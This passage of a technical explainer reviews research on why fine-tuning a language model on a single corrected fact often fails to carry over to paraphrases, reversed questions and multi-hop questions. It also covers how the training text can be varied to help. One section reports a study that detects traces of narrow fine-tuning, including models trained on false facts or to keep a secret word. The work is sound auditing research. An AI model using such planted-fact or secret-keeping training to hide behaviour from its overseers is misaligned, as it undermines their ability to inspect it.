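The share of the gain that the model lost grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The table gives the decay rate for the 7-billion-parameter model at two stages of its original training. A higher number means faster forgetting.

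| Test | 500 billion tokens, same passage | 500 billion tokens, paraphrases | 1.5 trillion tokens, same passage | 1.5 trillion tokens, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Combined statements | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

At the earlier stage, forgetting was slower on every test when the passages varied. At the later stage, varied passages made no difference on paraphrased tests, and forgetting was faster with them for combined statements, so the benefit is less general than the overall conclusion suggests.

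Chang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model, but longer original training made no clear difference. They also reduced the batch size, the number of texts used in each training step, from 2,048 to 128. Each exposure then raised the probabilities more, but the gains faded faster, especially for combined statements. Fine-tuning usually uses batches of 128 texts or fewer.

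This experiment differs from the NATO edit in two important ways. The invented subjects had no earlier answer to displace, and the decay happened while the model trained on large amounts of other text. Training on the NATO sentence alone involves no other text, so this kind of forgetting would begin only with later training. Chang and colleagues also measured probabilities rather than written answers, so a large gain might not have changed what the model would write.

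### Penalising the old answer

An editor can train against "Finland" as well as for "Sweden", usually by reversing the sign of the gradient for the unwanted answer. This lowers Finland's logit in proportion to 1 − P(Finland) and raises every other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's own probability. On its own, the penalty therefore raises the logit of the most likely alternative most, whether or not that alternative is correct.

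Ren and Sutherland call the result the "squeezing effect". Suppose that, for some paraphrase, the model gives 70% to North Macedonia, which joined NATO in 2020, 25% to Sweden and 1% to Finland, with the remaining 4% spread thinly over other tokens. One large training step against Finland (η = 1) lowers its probability to 0.2% and raises North Macedonia's to 79%. Sweden's falls to 18% even though its logit rises, because North Macedonia's logit rises by more.

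For a model with fixed hidden states, like the toy model above, Ren shows that such a step always lowers the probability of the penalised answer and raises that of the most likely other answer. The remaining answers tend to lose more probability when the model is already confident in one answer, and when the penalised answer is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same effect in models that process images and text. It also traces the problem to penalties on already unlikely answers, and attributes it to poorly controlled gradients rather than to a basic flaw in training on preferred and rejected answers.

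Rewarding Sweden and penalising Finland with equal strength on the same prompt avoids the problem, at least for one-word answers. The two gradients add up to a push of +1 on Sweden's logit, −1 on Finland's and 0 on every other, and this push does not fade as Sweden becomes more likely. In the toy model, the trained wording would reach a margin of +7 in about 100 steps instead of 11,000, but every similar prompt would shift just as far, including those that should stay the same.

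With longer answers, the two gradients cancel less completely. If training rewards "Sweden, which joined in March 2024" and penalises "Finland, which joined in April 2023", the words after the first have different contexts in the two texts, and the penalty falls on a true statement about Finland. Ren tested the general point in a small artificial model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. Rewarding random sequences alone spread the model's probabilities more evenly, but also penalising other random sequences of the same length concentrated them on a few tokens.

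The squeezing effect matters in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO makes smaller updates for a pair once the model separates the two answers well, but long runs can still make even the preferred answers less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute this drop to the squeezing effect, which builds up as training penalises many unlikely answers across the training set.

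For the NATO edit, ordinary training on "Sweden" already lowers the logit for "Finland" more than any other while "Finland" is the leading answer. An extra penalty on "Finland" can help most at that stage, and it becomes risky once "Finland" is improbable.

### The size and place of the changes

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which fine-tuned models stayed very close to the originals and the changes mostly affected the upper layers. Much of that research concerned training for whole tasks rather than single facts.

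A small change in the weights can still affect how the model processes text on any subject. Minder and colleagues compared 33 models before and after fine-tuning on narrow material. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the others had learned behaviors such as giving bad medical advice or keeping a word secret in a guessing game. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through both versions of each model. For each of the first five token positions, they measured the difference between the two versions' hidden states in a middle layer and averaged it over the texts.

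The average difference reflected the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the difference into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to that subject. When they added a scaled-up version of the difference to the hidden states while the model was writing, the model produced text resembling its training documents. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it wrote something like a baking manual.

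They also gave the information to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The traces were much weaker or absent after the kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant.

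Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by favouring baking in every context. To test this, they removed the shift by replacing that component of the hidden states with the original model's values. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their training documents. The Qwen and Llama models also did better on ordinary text, but the result for Google's Gemma was unclear because its hidden states had changed so much overall.

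A single repeated sentence is an even narrower training set than those used in the experiments. Every training step makes "NATO" and "Sweden" more likely, and no other text in the run counteracts this. The experiments did not include this case, but the same reasoning suggests that part of the effect would be to make the model more likely to mention Sweden in general.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data reduced the shift. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 training documents weakened the traces considerably, and with 80,000 added, the steered text was about as different from the training documents as normal output was. The models also learned the false facts less well, though the loss was small in two of the three models tested and substantial only in Llama 3.2 1B.

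## Why the correction can stay with the trained wording

When two prompts have low similarity, a gradient step on one may not change the answer to the other. This doesn't explain why a model would learn the NATO correction in a form that works for one sentence and little else. Researchers have offered several explanations, each predicting a somewhat different set of failures.

### Many models fit the same sentence

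Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, start from what training measures. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Training brings those probabilities closer to a target distribution *p*, and the usual measure of the remaining distance is

KL(*p*, model) = sum over texts *x* of *p*(*x*) × log(*p*(*x*) / model(*x*))

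In the NATO edit, *p*(*x*) is 1 for "The newest member of NATO is Sweden" and 0 for every other text, so only that sentence contributes to the sum. The loss therefore depends on what the model predicts after "The newest member of NATO is" and after shorter beginnings of that sentence, but not on what it predicts after "Which country joined NATO most recently?"

Many different models can reach the same low loss. One might answer "Sweden" however the user words the question, another only for the trained sentence, and a third after any prompt that mentions NATO. Ye and colleagues call this non-identifiability, because the training text is not enough to identify which of these models the editor wants. They add that many settings of the weights can produce the same answers, so even a complete list of answers would not determine the weights.

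Factors other than the text must then determine the outcome. Ye and colleagues call these factors inductive biases. They include the model's state before the edit, the choice of layers to change and the details of the optimisation.

One example is MEMIT, which changes how selected layers respond to the subject of a fact. The edited model could follow the intended rule, "give the new answer when asked this question about the subject", or a cruder one, "give the new answer whenever the subject appears". In tests with false facts, such as that the musician Spike Hughes came from Philadelphia, three edited models mostly followed the cruder rule. On other questions about the same subject, such as Hughes's profession, they rated the new answer above the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% before the edit. For the same question about other people, the rate rose only from 10–16%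 to 18–21%.

MEMIT and its successors usually search for the new hidden state with a learning rate of 0.5, which pushes that state far outside the normal range. When Ye and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01 and allowed more steps, the edits still succeeded, and the model did better on every measure than with MEMIT-LTI, a variant designed to prevent such side effects.

Non-identifiability means that a low loss on the trained sentence guarantees nothing about the model's answer to a paraphrase. It does not imply that the model will get the paraphrase wrong, since language models often generalise well even though every finite training set leaves their answers to most prompts undetermined. It also gives no way to tell an easy paraphrase from a hard one.

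In these tests, plain fine-tuning made the new answer more probable than the old one for 98% to 99% of paraphrases in the three larger models, and for 87% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. But the same models preferred the new answer on 81% to nearly 100% of other questions about the subject. A model that answers "Sweden" when asked which country joined NATO last has learned little if it also answers "Sweden" when asked which country hosts NATO's headquarters. Ye and colleagues use the argument mainly to explain failures on multi-hop questions, though their edited models answered many of these correctly in an ordinary chat format.

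### Words that occur together

A model can learn to predict "Sweden" when "newest", "member" and "NATO" have just appeared, without representing the membership relation. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that fine-tuning favours such word patterns because they are easier to learn than relations and can reduce the loss just as far.

One experiment used 20 invented countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. One set of training texts stated every fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The other set referred to each answer only indirectly. With real names, such a passage would assign red to London, green to Paris and blue to Rome, and then state that the capital of France is green. All three cities appear equally often with France, so word counts don't reveal the capital. The model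 has to connect France to Paris through the colour, which has no meaning outside that passage.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The models trained on direct statements had learned which city went with which country, but they gave "Copperton" about the same probability after both prompts. The models trained on indirect references did distinguish the two prompts, so the failure was not a general inability to handle negation.

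The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on other questions, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Question | Trained on direct statements | Trained on indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison that needs common sense | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two facts combined | 38.8% | 92.5% |

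The problem also occurred in a larger model. When Llama 3 70B was trained with LoRA on direct statements, it answered 35.0% of the two-fact questions correctly, compared with 91.2% when it was trained on indirect references.

The researchers also undid the training layer by layer to see which changes mattered. After training on direct statements, answers to direct questions depended on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third. They concluded that the model stores word patterns and usable facts in different places. To test this, they reset the upper two-thirds of the layers and trained the model again on the same statements. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple choice and from 38.8% to 51.2% on two-fact questions. Training only the lowest third from the start did not help, apparently because the model then learned the shortcut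 in those layers instead. So the location of a change is only a rough guide to what the model has learned.

This explanation only partly fits failures on paraphrases. The models trained on direct statements answered every direct question, even though questions are worded differently from statements. A model that relies on word patterns should be able to answer "Which country is NATO's newest member?", which keeps the important words, but have trouble with "Who joined the alliance last?", which replaces them.

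The indirect passages differed from the direct ones in word count, and they also required the model to link two statements through a shared attribute. The two-fact test requires something similar, so practice may explain some of the indirect passages' advantage.

The gap was smaller for real facts. Zhang and colleagues used MQuAKE-T, a test set of recent changes in Wikipedia that are similar to the NATO edit. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 27.4% of the multi-hop questions before training, 61.3% after training on direct statements and 74.6% after training on indirect references. But the model could already answer 81.3% of the single-fact questions, so much of this material was not new to it.

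### A fact learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. They used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions of celebrities and paired them at random, so nothing in the model's earlier training could help. Some facts always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". When a prompt reversed the trained order, the fine-tuned models gave the correct continuation no more probability than a random one.

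Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six chat models on the same facts and added multiple-choice questions with four options. They scored open answers by the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Order in training | Question supplies | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
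| Name first | Name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Description | 86.1 | 31.4 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9 | 28.1 |

The reversal curse appears in both directions on the open questions. The likely cause is that these models learn only to predict later words from earlier ones. Training on "The newest member of NATO is Sweden" teaches the model to predict "Sweden" from "NATO" but not "NATO" from "Sweden", and a weight change that helps with the first prediction may not help with the second.

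A comparison in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this account. It tested Llama against GLM, which has a different training objective and learned to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. When given a name and asked for the matching description, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning then raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

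The multiple-choice results are harder to explain. When the prompt listed the options, the models could reverse the name-first facts, so they had learned more from training than their open answers showed. But with description-first facts, their accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, even in the trained direction.

Lin and colleagues traced this to how the models recall facts. When they asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, between about 70% and 100% of the recalled facts began with a name. A model that has learned only to go from a description to a name recalls little when it starts from the name. One model correctly recalled that someone had composed an underwater symphony, but named a person from the wrong option as the composer. The results also count against co-occurrence as a complete explanation, because the names and descriptions appeared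 together equally often in either order.

The NATO sentence puts the description first, so "Sweden is the newest member of NATO" might be more useful to train on. This is uncertain because Lin and colleagues used invented people, who were not in the models' earlier training data, whereas any model has already been trained on a lot of text about Sweden and NATO.

Later findings have narrowed the reversal curse but not eliminated it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens, though adding reversed text helps. Zhang and colleagues' models answered about half of the reversed questions after training on direct statements and nearly all of them after training on indirect references. Mehri and Schütze (2026), reviewing earlier work in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning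 Generalizes After It*, still call the evidence mixed on inferences that follow necessarily from known facts, including inverse relations. An editor who trains an ordinary language model on one order of a fact should expect it to fail on open questions in the other order.

### Stored where later steps cannot use it

A model may also learn a fact properly but store it in layers where the rest of the computation cannot use it. Dai, Rao and colleagues tested this idea in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), using six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and facts from biomedical and academic databases. Before training, the models correctly answered about 4% to 6% of questions about these facts.

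Each training question covered one fact. For example, the model learned that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. In a "chaining" question, the model had to name the drug that targets the proteins expressed in the embryo. In an "intersection" question, it had to name what two facts had in common, such as the protein that carries two given drugs. Intersection questions are easier because their answer is also the answer to the training questions.

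Dai and colleagues call the difference between recalling a fact and reasoning with it the "Knowing-Using Gap". The model is less accurate when it reasons with a fact than when it recalls it, and it learns to reason with the fact later. To measure this delay, they trained a fresh copy of the model on the facts behind each question for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. Qwen2.5-3B learned the facts after 2.5 epochs on average with full fine-tuning and 10.9 with LoRA. In the runs where it came to answer the chaining question reliably, it took 4.6 epochs with full fine-tuning and 16.9 with LoRA. At the end of training, it answered 61% of the chaining questions with full fine-tuning and 32% with LoRA.

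Accuracy on the chaining questions was much lower when one model learned many facts together. In tests with 100 to 10,000 facts, the models recalled at least 98% of the facts but correctly answered only 8% to 18% of the chaining questions. Larger models did not close the gap.

#### Moving a hidden state to another layer

The researchers then looked for the missing facts with a method they call self-patching. Applied to the question "What is the capital of NATO's newest member?", it would work as follows:

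1. Run the fine-tuned model on the question and record the hidden states at "NATO" after every layer.
2. Run the same question again, but at one target layer replace the hidden state at "NATO" with the state recorded at a different source layer.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the computation and check whether the answer is "Stockholm".
4. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

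Self-patching changes no weights and adds no information from outside the model. If the answer becomes correct, the source layer already contained useful information that the model was not using at the target layer. Unlike causal tracing, which needs a run in which the model answers correctly, self-patching also works on questions the model gets wrong.

The table gives the results for the two largest models after training on 1,000 facts.

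| Model and subject | Trained questions | Chaining questions | Chaining questions, best layer pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic | 98.2% | 6.8% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic | 97.5% | 7.2% | 22.2% |

The most effective changes moved a state from an early or a late layer into a middle one. Dai and colleagues infer that the middle layers combine the facts. If "Sweden" becomes available only in a late layer, the layers that could look up the capital have already run. The researchers were surprised that early states were useful, because these states had to skip several layers to have an effect.

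They also repeated the scan during training. Among the runs that eventually succeeded, patching between some pair of layers already produced the full answer in 73% of runs for Llama 3.1 8B and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B when the model had just memorised the facts. Without patching, the models answered correctly at that point in only 12% and 5% of these runs. With further training, states from more and more layers became usable, until the model could answer correctly without patching. In the failed runs, this spread stopped before the model reached that point.

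Dai and colleagues attribute the problem to the fading gradient. The training questions require only the single fact, which the model can produce from a late layer. Once it does so with near certainty, there is almost no gradient left to spread the fact into the middle layers. Whether the model can use the fact then depends on how far it has spread into those layers before training stalls.

#### How much the patching proves

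The 50.4% is an upper bound on what moving the state can achieve. The researchers counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and the best pair could differ from question to question. A model in use would have no answer key for choosing the pair. Trying many pairs also makes a lucky right answer more likely. Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, has 36 layers and so 1,296 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of giving the right answer by luck, about 73% of questions would count as recovered. Real pairs behave alike, so luck must matter far less than this.

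As a control, the researchers inserted a hidden state from an unrelated question, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 12.4% to 19.4%. The control tried only one position per layer rather than every layer pair, so it had fewer chances to succeed. A better check inserted the hidden state from the trained single-fact question into the chaining question. Mostly the same layer pairs worked (a correlation of 0.80), as one would expect if the inserted state carried the learned fact.

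Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason in two written steps raised its accuracy to 39.0%. This fits the idea that the model has the facts but cannot combine them in a single pass through its layers. For this model, much of the gap therefore closes without any change to the hidden states.

#### A training remedy

Dai and colleagues turned the diagnosis into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation. It adds a term to the usual loss:

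loss = answer loss + λ × average of ‖*h*(middle) − *h*(late)‖² / ‖*h*(late)‖²

Here *h*(middle) and *h*(late) are the hidden states of the first entity halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers, and the average is over that entity's tokens. The method treats the late state as a fixed target, so training moves the middle state toward it. λ sets the strength of this term, which can still change the weights when the answer loss is almost zero.

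With λ = 1, accuracy on chaining questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B. The Llama models gained less, rising from 8.9% to 10.6% with 1 billion parameters and from 13.2% to 15.7% with 3 billion. All four models still recalled about 98% of the facts. Applying the same term to the tokens just before the entity didn't improve accuracy, so its placement mattered. The improvement was consistent across repeated runs, but even the best model failed more than four-fifths of the chaining questions. Either the method moves the facts imperfectly or their location is only part of the problem.

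### What earlier training makes possible

A model can sometimes draw the right inferences from a new fact. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested whether it could infer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. They ranked the correct answer among the answers to all the test questions, with 0 as the top rank. Its average rank was 9.25 before fine-tuning and 0.00 afterwards, although the model had never seen the inference.

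Feng and colleagues explain this with three groups of components. One group stores the new fact as a change in its weights. Components before it turn the prompt into a form that retrieves the fact, and components after it turn the fact into the answer. In the NATO example, the later components would turn "Sweden" into "Stockholm". They call the earlier and later groups "extractive structures". Fine-tuning can rely on these structures because they already exist.

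The model needs the fact in different layers to answer different questions. The researchers showed this by freezing some of the 32 layers during fine-tuning. With the first 24 frozen, the model still learned where John Doe lived, but the average rank of the correct language worsened to 6.50. Freezing the last 8 layers hardly affected the rank. The reverse held when the new fact came at the end of the chain. In those tests, the model learned that John Doe was the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city with a particular temple. Freezing the last 8 layers worsened the average rank from 1.80 to 6.60, while freezing the first 24 did not worsen it.

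By the same logic, the model needs the correction in earlier layers to answer "What is the capital of NATO's newest member?", because it must look up the capital after that. It needs the correction in later layers to answer "Which country last joined the alliance based in Brussels?", because it must first identify NATO. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that usable facts are only in the lowest third of the layers.

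Feng and colleagues propose that a model develops extractive structures when, during its original training, it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. They tested this with an invented rule that linked each city to an animal, so that a person's connection to Tokyo, for example, implied a connection to the tiger. The model could apply the rule to new people if the facts came before their consequences in training, or were mixed with them. It did much worse if all the consequences came first, although it memorised the sentences equally well in each case.

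In a further test, they took the weight changes from the stage when the model learned the consequences and added them to a copy trained on different facts. The average rank of those facts' consequences improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Weight changes from a model trained only on the consequences improved it only to 8.38. The changes therefore encoded a general way of drawing the inference, along with some memorised answers.

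How a model's existing knowledge is organised also affects how well it generalises from further training. Mehri and Schütze took 70 relations that models already knew, such as the continent of each city, and gave every answer an arbitrary new label. If Europe became "crab", a model that learned to link Paris with "crab" should also link Munich with it. They first used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, to measure how easily the original answer could be read from each subject. Across 11 models, this measure correlated with success on unseen subjects at 0.87 to 0.92, and it was a better predictor than the model's ability to recall the original fact. The test concerned new relations rather than corrections or paraphrases, but it identifies one of the biases that Ye and colleagues leave unspecified.

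Feng's results look much better than Dai's partly because the tests differ. Feng and colleagues checked whether the correct answer ranked first in a short list, which can happen even if the model would write something else, whereas Dai and colleagues required the exact answer. Dai's chaining questions also combined two new facts, while Feng's combined a new fact with a familiar one. The NATO edit resembles Feng's case, since any model has already learned that Stockholm is the capital of Sweden. But OLMo-7B had no earlier answer for where John Doe lived, whereas a model that has learned "Finland" may keep using that answer in a longer chain.

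### Which failures each explanation predicts

The table sets out what each explanation implies for the NATO edit, assuming that the model has learned the trained sentence.

| Explanation | Paraphrase | Reversed question | Multi-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models fit the sentence | Could go either way | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Words that occur together | Fails if the key words change | No clear prediction | Fails |
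| One direction only | Works if the order stays the same | Fails | Fails if a step needs the reverse order |
| Stored in the wrong layers | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Fails |
| Extractive structures | Works for familiar wordings | Depends on earlier training | Works for familiar kinds of inference |

Only the co-occurrence account directly predicts that some paraphrases will fail. It agrees with Matelsky and colleagues' finding that training on one sentence affects another mainly through shared words, and with Chen and colleagues' finding that different wordings of a fact often rely on different neurons. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives theoretical support, showing that a very simple model can store a fact and still fail to produce it in a new prompt format if fine-tuning covered too few of the ways earlier training expressed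 the relation.

Dai and colleagues' account is about multi-hop questions, and they did not test paraphrases of the single facts. A poor result on "What is the capital of NATO's newest member?" is therefore weak evidence that the correction is tied to one wording. The model may answer every direct question correctly and still be unable to use the answer in a longer chain of reasoning.

How the model retrieves the fact could matter for both kinds of question. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes two routes in fine-tuned models: adding the new information while processing the entity's name, and recalling it at the last token, just before answering. Some facts need both routes, and for others either one is enough. A correction available at "NATO" could serve many questions. One that appears only at the last token of "The newest member of NATO is" may depend on that ending and come too late for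 the model to use in another step.

A few prompts can help distinguish these possibilities. If the edited model completes "The newest member of NATO is not" with "Sweden", it has probably learned a word pattern. If it names Sweden as the country that hosts NATO's headquarters, it has tied the new answer to NATO itself. If it handles paraphrases but can't give the capital of NATO's newest member unless asked to name the country first, it has learned the fact but cannot yet combine it with another fact in a single pass.

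## Writing the training text: paraphrases, questions, reversals and documents

Training on a single sentence does not determine how the model answers most other prompts, so an editor who wants the correction to carry over to them can begin by training on more text. A language model can easily write this text, but choosing what kind to request is harder, because rewordings, questions, written-out conclusions and whole documents improve different answers.

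### Rewordings, and facts that should stay the same

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, used ordinary fine-tuning and changed mainly the training text. They trained GPT-J on 10,000 false facts from CounterFact, a standard test collection. One of these was that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English.

The first change was to compute the loss only on the answer, not on the prompt. The second was to add 15 variants of each sentence. The paper calls these paraphrases, but they keep the original wording and only add a few random words, generated by the unedited model, in front of it, as in "The present invention relates. The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." The third was to add 20 unrelated facts per edit, such as the founding of the shop chain Crate & Barrel in Chicago. The full set had 360,000 sentences, and training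 took a little over two hours on eight graphics processors.

| Training text | New answer, trained wording | New answer, paraphrases | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited sentences only | 80% | 59% | 37% |
| Loss on the answer only | 97% | 62% | 35% |
| Random openings added | 100% | 93% | 38% |
| Unrelated facts added as well | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| MEMIT, for comparison | 99% | 89% | 74% |

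The random openings raised the paraphrase score by 30 points but did little for neighbouring facts. The unrelated facts helped with neighbouring facts but did little for paraphrases. Random words may help because they change the hidden states before the answer, so the model cannot tie "English" to one exact state. The scores are lenient, since an edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one.

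They also hide damage to the model's writing. The model's score for variety in its word sequences fell from 622 to 352 after training on the full set. When Gangadhar and Stratos mixed in ordinary Wikipedia text, with a tenth of the weight in the loss, the variety score recovered to 609 and the combined editing score fell by less than two points.

In tests of one edit at a time on the smaller GPT-2 XL, similar facts protected the model better than random ones. The new answer then carried over to 87% of paraphrases, compared with 96% for ROME. In the NATO example, similar facts would include the newest members of other organisations.

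### Variety in wording and order

The best-known evidence for training on real rewordings comes from models trained from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained a small GPT-2 model on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and then asked it about the other half.

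The model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6%. It answered 41% when the five biographies differed only in wording, and 70% when they used the same six sentences in different orders, so in this experiment order mattered more than wording. Even a model more than five times as large, trained 1,350 times on a single biography of each person, failed on nearly all the questions.

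To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only at the word just before the employer's name. Earlier, its accuracy was about 2%. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birth date, home town and university works at Meta, without connecting the employer to the person's name. A question that gives only the name would therefore not be enough for the model to recall the employer. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier could read almost every attribute as soon as the name had appeared.

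Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to rewrite important documents before the original training, because fine-tuning is often too late to fix the problem. They report that their results also hold with data on 20 million people and a model with a billion parameters, and that other researchers have confirmed them for Llama 7B. But their warning concerns facts that a model has already memorised in a rigid form. Someone correcting a fact introduces the new one during fine-tuning and can vary its wording then, which helped with paraphrases in experiments by Chang and colleagues.

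An ordinary language model may also need less variety in the new text than one trained from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training a model on varied biographies of some people improved its answers about others who had only one biography. A model already trained on thousands of different texts about Sweden and NATO has had far more varied training than theirs.

### Questions and articles

Training on questions can partly replace training on varied wordings. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. The model learned the facts first from the questions and only later from the biographies, which they compare to studying to pass a test.

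Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, examined whether questions have the same advantage in fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles, going through them 40 times. The articles covered weather and sports in 2024, after the model's original training text ended. The model then answered only 11% of exam-style questions correctly, such as what heat index was recorded in a Philippine town on April 28, 2024. By contrast, fine-tuning on sample conversations taught the model to write in ten different tones, which another model could identify from its replies with 96% accuracy.

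To find the cause of the difference, they varied five things:

- **Amount:** 20, 200 or 4,000 facts.
- **Kind of fact:** numbers, categories or emotions.
- **Subject:** a real entity, an invented one or a character for the model to play.
- **Training format:** questions with answers, longer conversations, role-play, encyclopedia-style articles, or worked reasoning that used the fact along the way.
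- **Test:** six tasks, including direct questions, gaps in an article and problems that required the fact as one step.

Each fact received about 10,000 characters of training text in every format. The researchers kept only test items that the model answered correctly five times out of five when the prompt contained the information. They produced nearly 700 fine-tuned models and ran all six tests on each, for a total of roughly 4,000 experiments.

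Training on questions with answers gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except reasoning. It even beat training on articles when the test was to fill a gap in an article. Every format had the same amount of text per fact, so quantity doesn't explain the difference. The biography experiments suggest a reason: in an article packed with facts, the model can learn to predict each fact from the ones before it, whereas a question isolates the subject and the relation.

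The Wikipedia test combined several difficulties, so its 11% result does not measure the effect of articles alone. Numbers were harder to learn than categories, especially from articles. The models' wrong numbers usually had the right order of magnitude but were still far from correct, such as 912 donors to a campaign instead of 578. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text grew in proportion. Accuracy differed little between facts about real entities, invented entities and the model's own character.

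Multi-step problems remained hard with every training format. Training on worked reasoning helped most with these problems, but models trained this way did worse on direct questions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone may not be enough for reasoning that depends on new facts.

The correction from "Finland" to "Sweden" is at the easy end of this range because it is a single fact with a categorical answer. The number of members and the accession date are numerical, so correcting them probably takes more examples than correcting the name.

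### Conclusions written out in advance

A model can often draw conclusions from a fact in its prompt that it cannot draw after being fine-tuned on the same fact. To address this, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, had a model write out conclusions from facts in its prompt, then fine-tuned on the facts and conclusions together.

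The extra text came from two kinds of prompt. The first contained a single sentence and instructions to rephrase and reverse it, with examples such as reversing "trillips are taller than zax" to "zax are shorter than trillips". The second contained the entire training set and instructions to list everything that followed from one chosen document in combination with the rest. The second method takes much more compute, because the model has to process the whole training set again for every document.

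A fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near zero when it had to choose which name matched a description of one of the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse experiments. It always chose names that had appeared as answers during training. The unmodified model scored almost perfectly when its prompt contained all the facts, and a model fine-tuned with the added conclusions did about as well.

The same approach helped with syllogisms. One training text stated that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon, and the test was whether the model would conclude that all troff are yomp. Ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better than guessing, putting the facts in the prompt did better still, and fine-tuning with the conclusions written out did best overall.

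A larger test covered 110 categories of animals and objects, all with nonsense names. In this test, the added text improved answers even to simple rewordings of trained facts. It helped little with categories about which the training set gave only one fact, the broader category they belonged to. It may likewise help little with an isolated correction about an obscure subject.

Lampinen and colleagues found that the added conclusions helped more when they also split the documents into sentences and trained the model on each one alone. Splitting prevents the model from relying on neighbouring sentences, which it did with the biographies. Without the added conclusions, splitting made results on the category test worse.

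These experiments used one model and mostly nonsense words, and they scored the probability of fixed answer options rather than written replies. Any mistake in the generated conclusions, such as a count of 31 NATO members, also becomes training text. The editor should therefore describe the change fully in the prompt and check the conclusions against the list of answers that should change.

### Memorising first and adding the wording later

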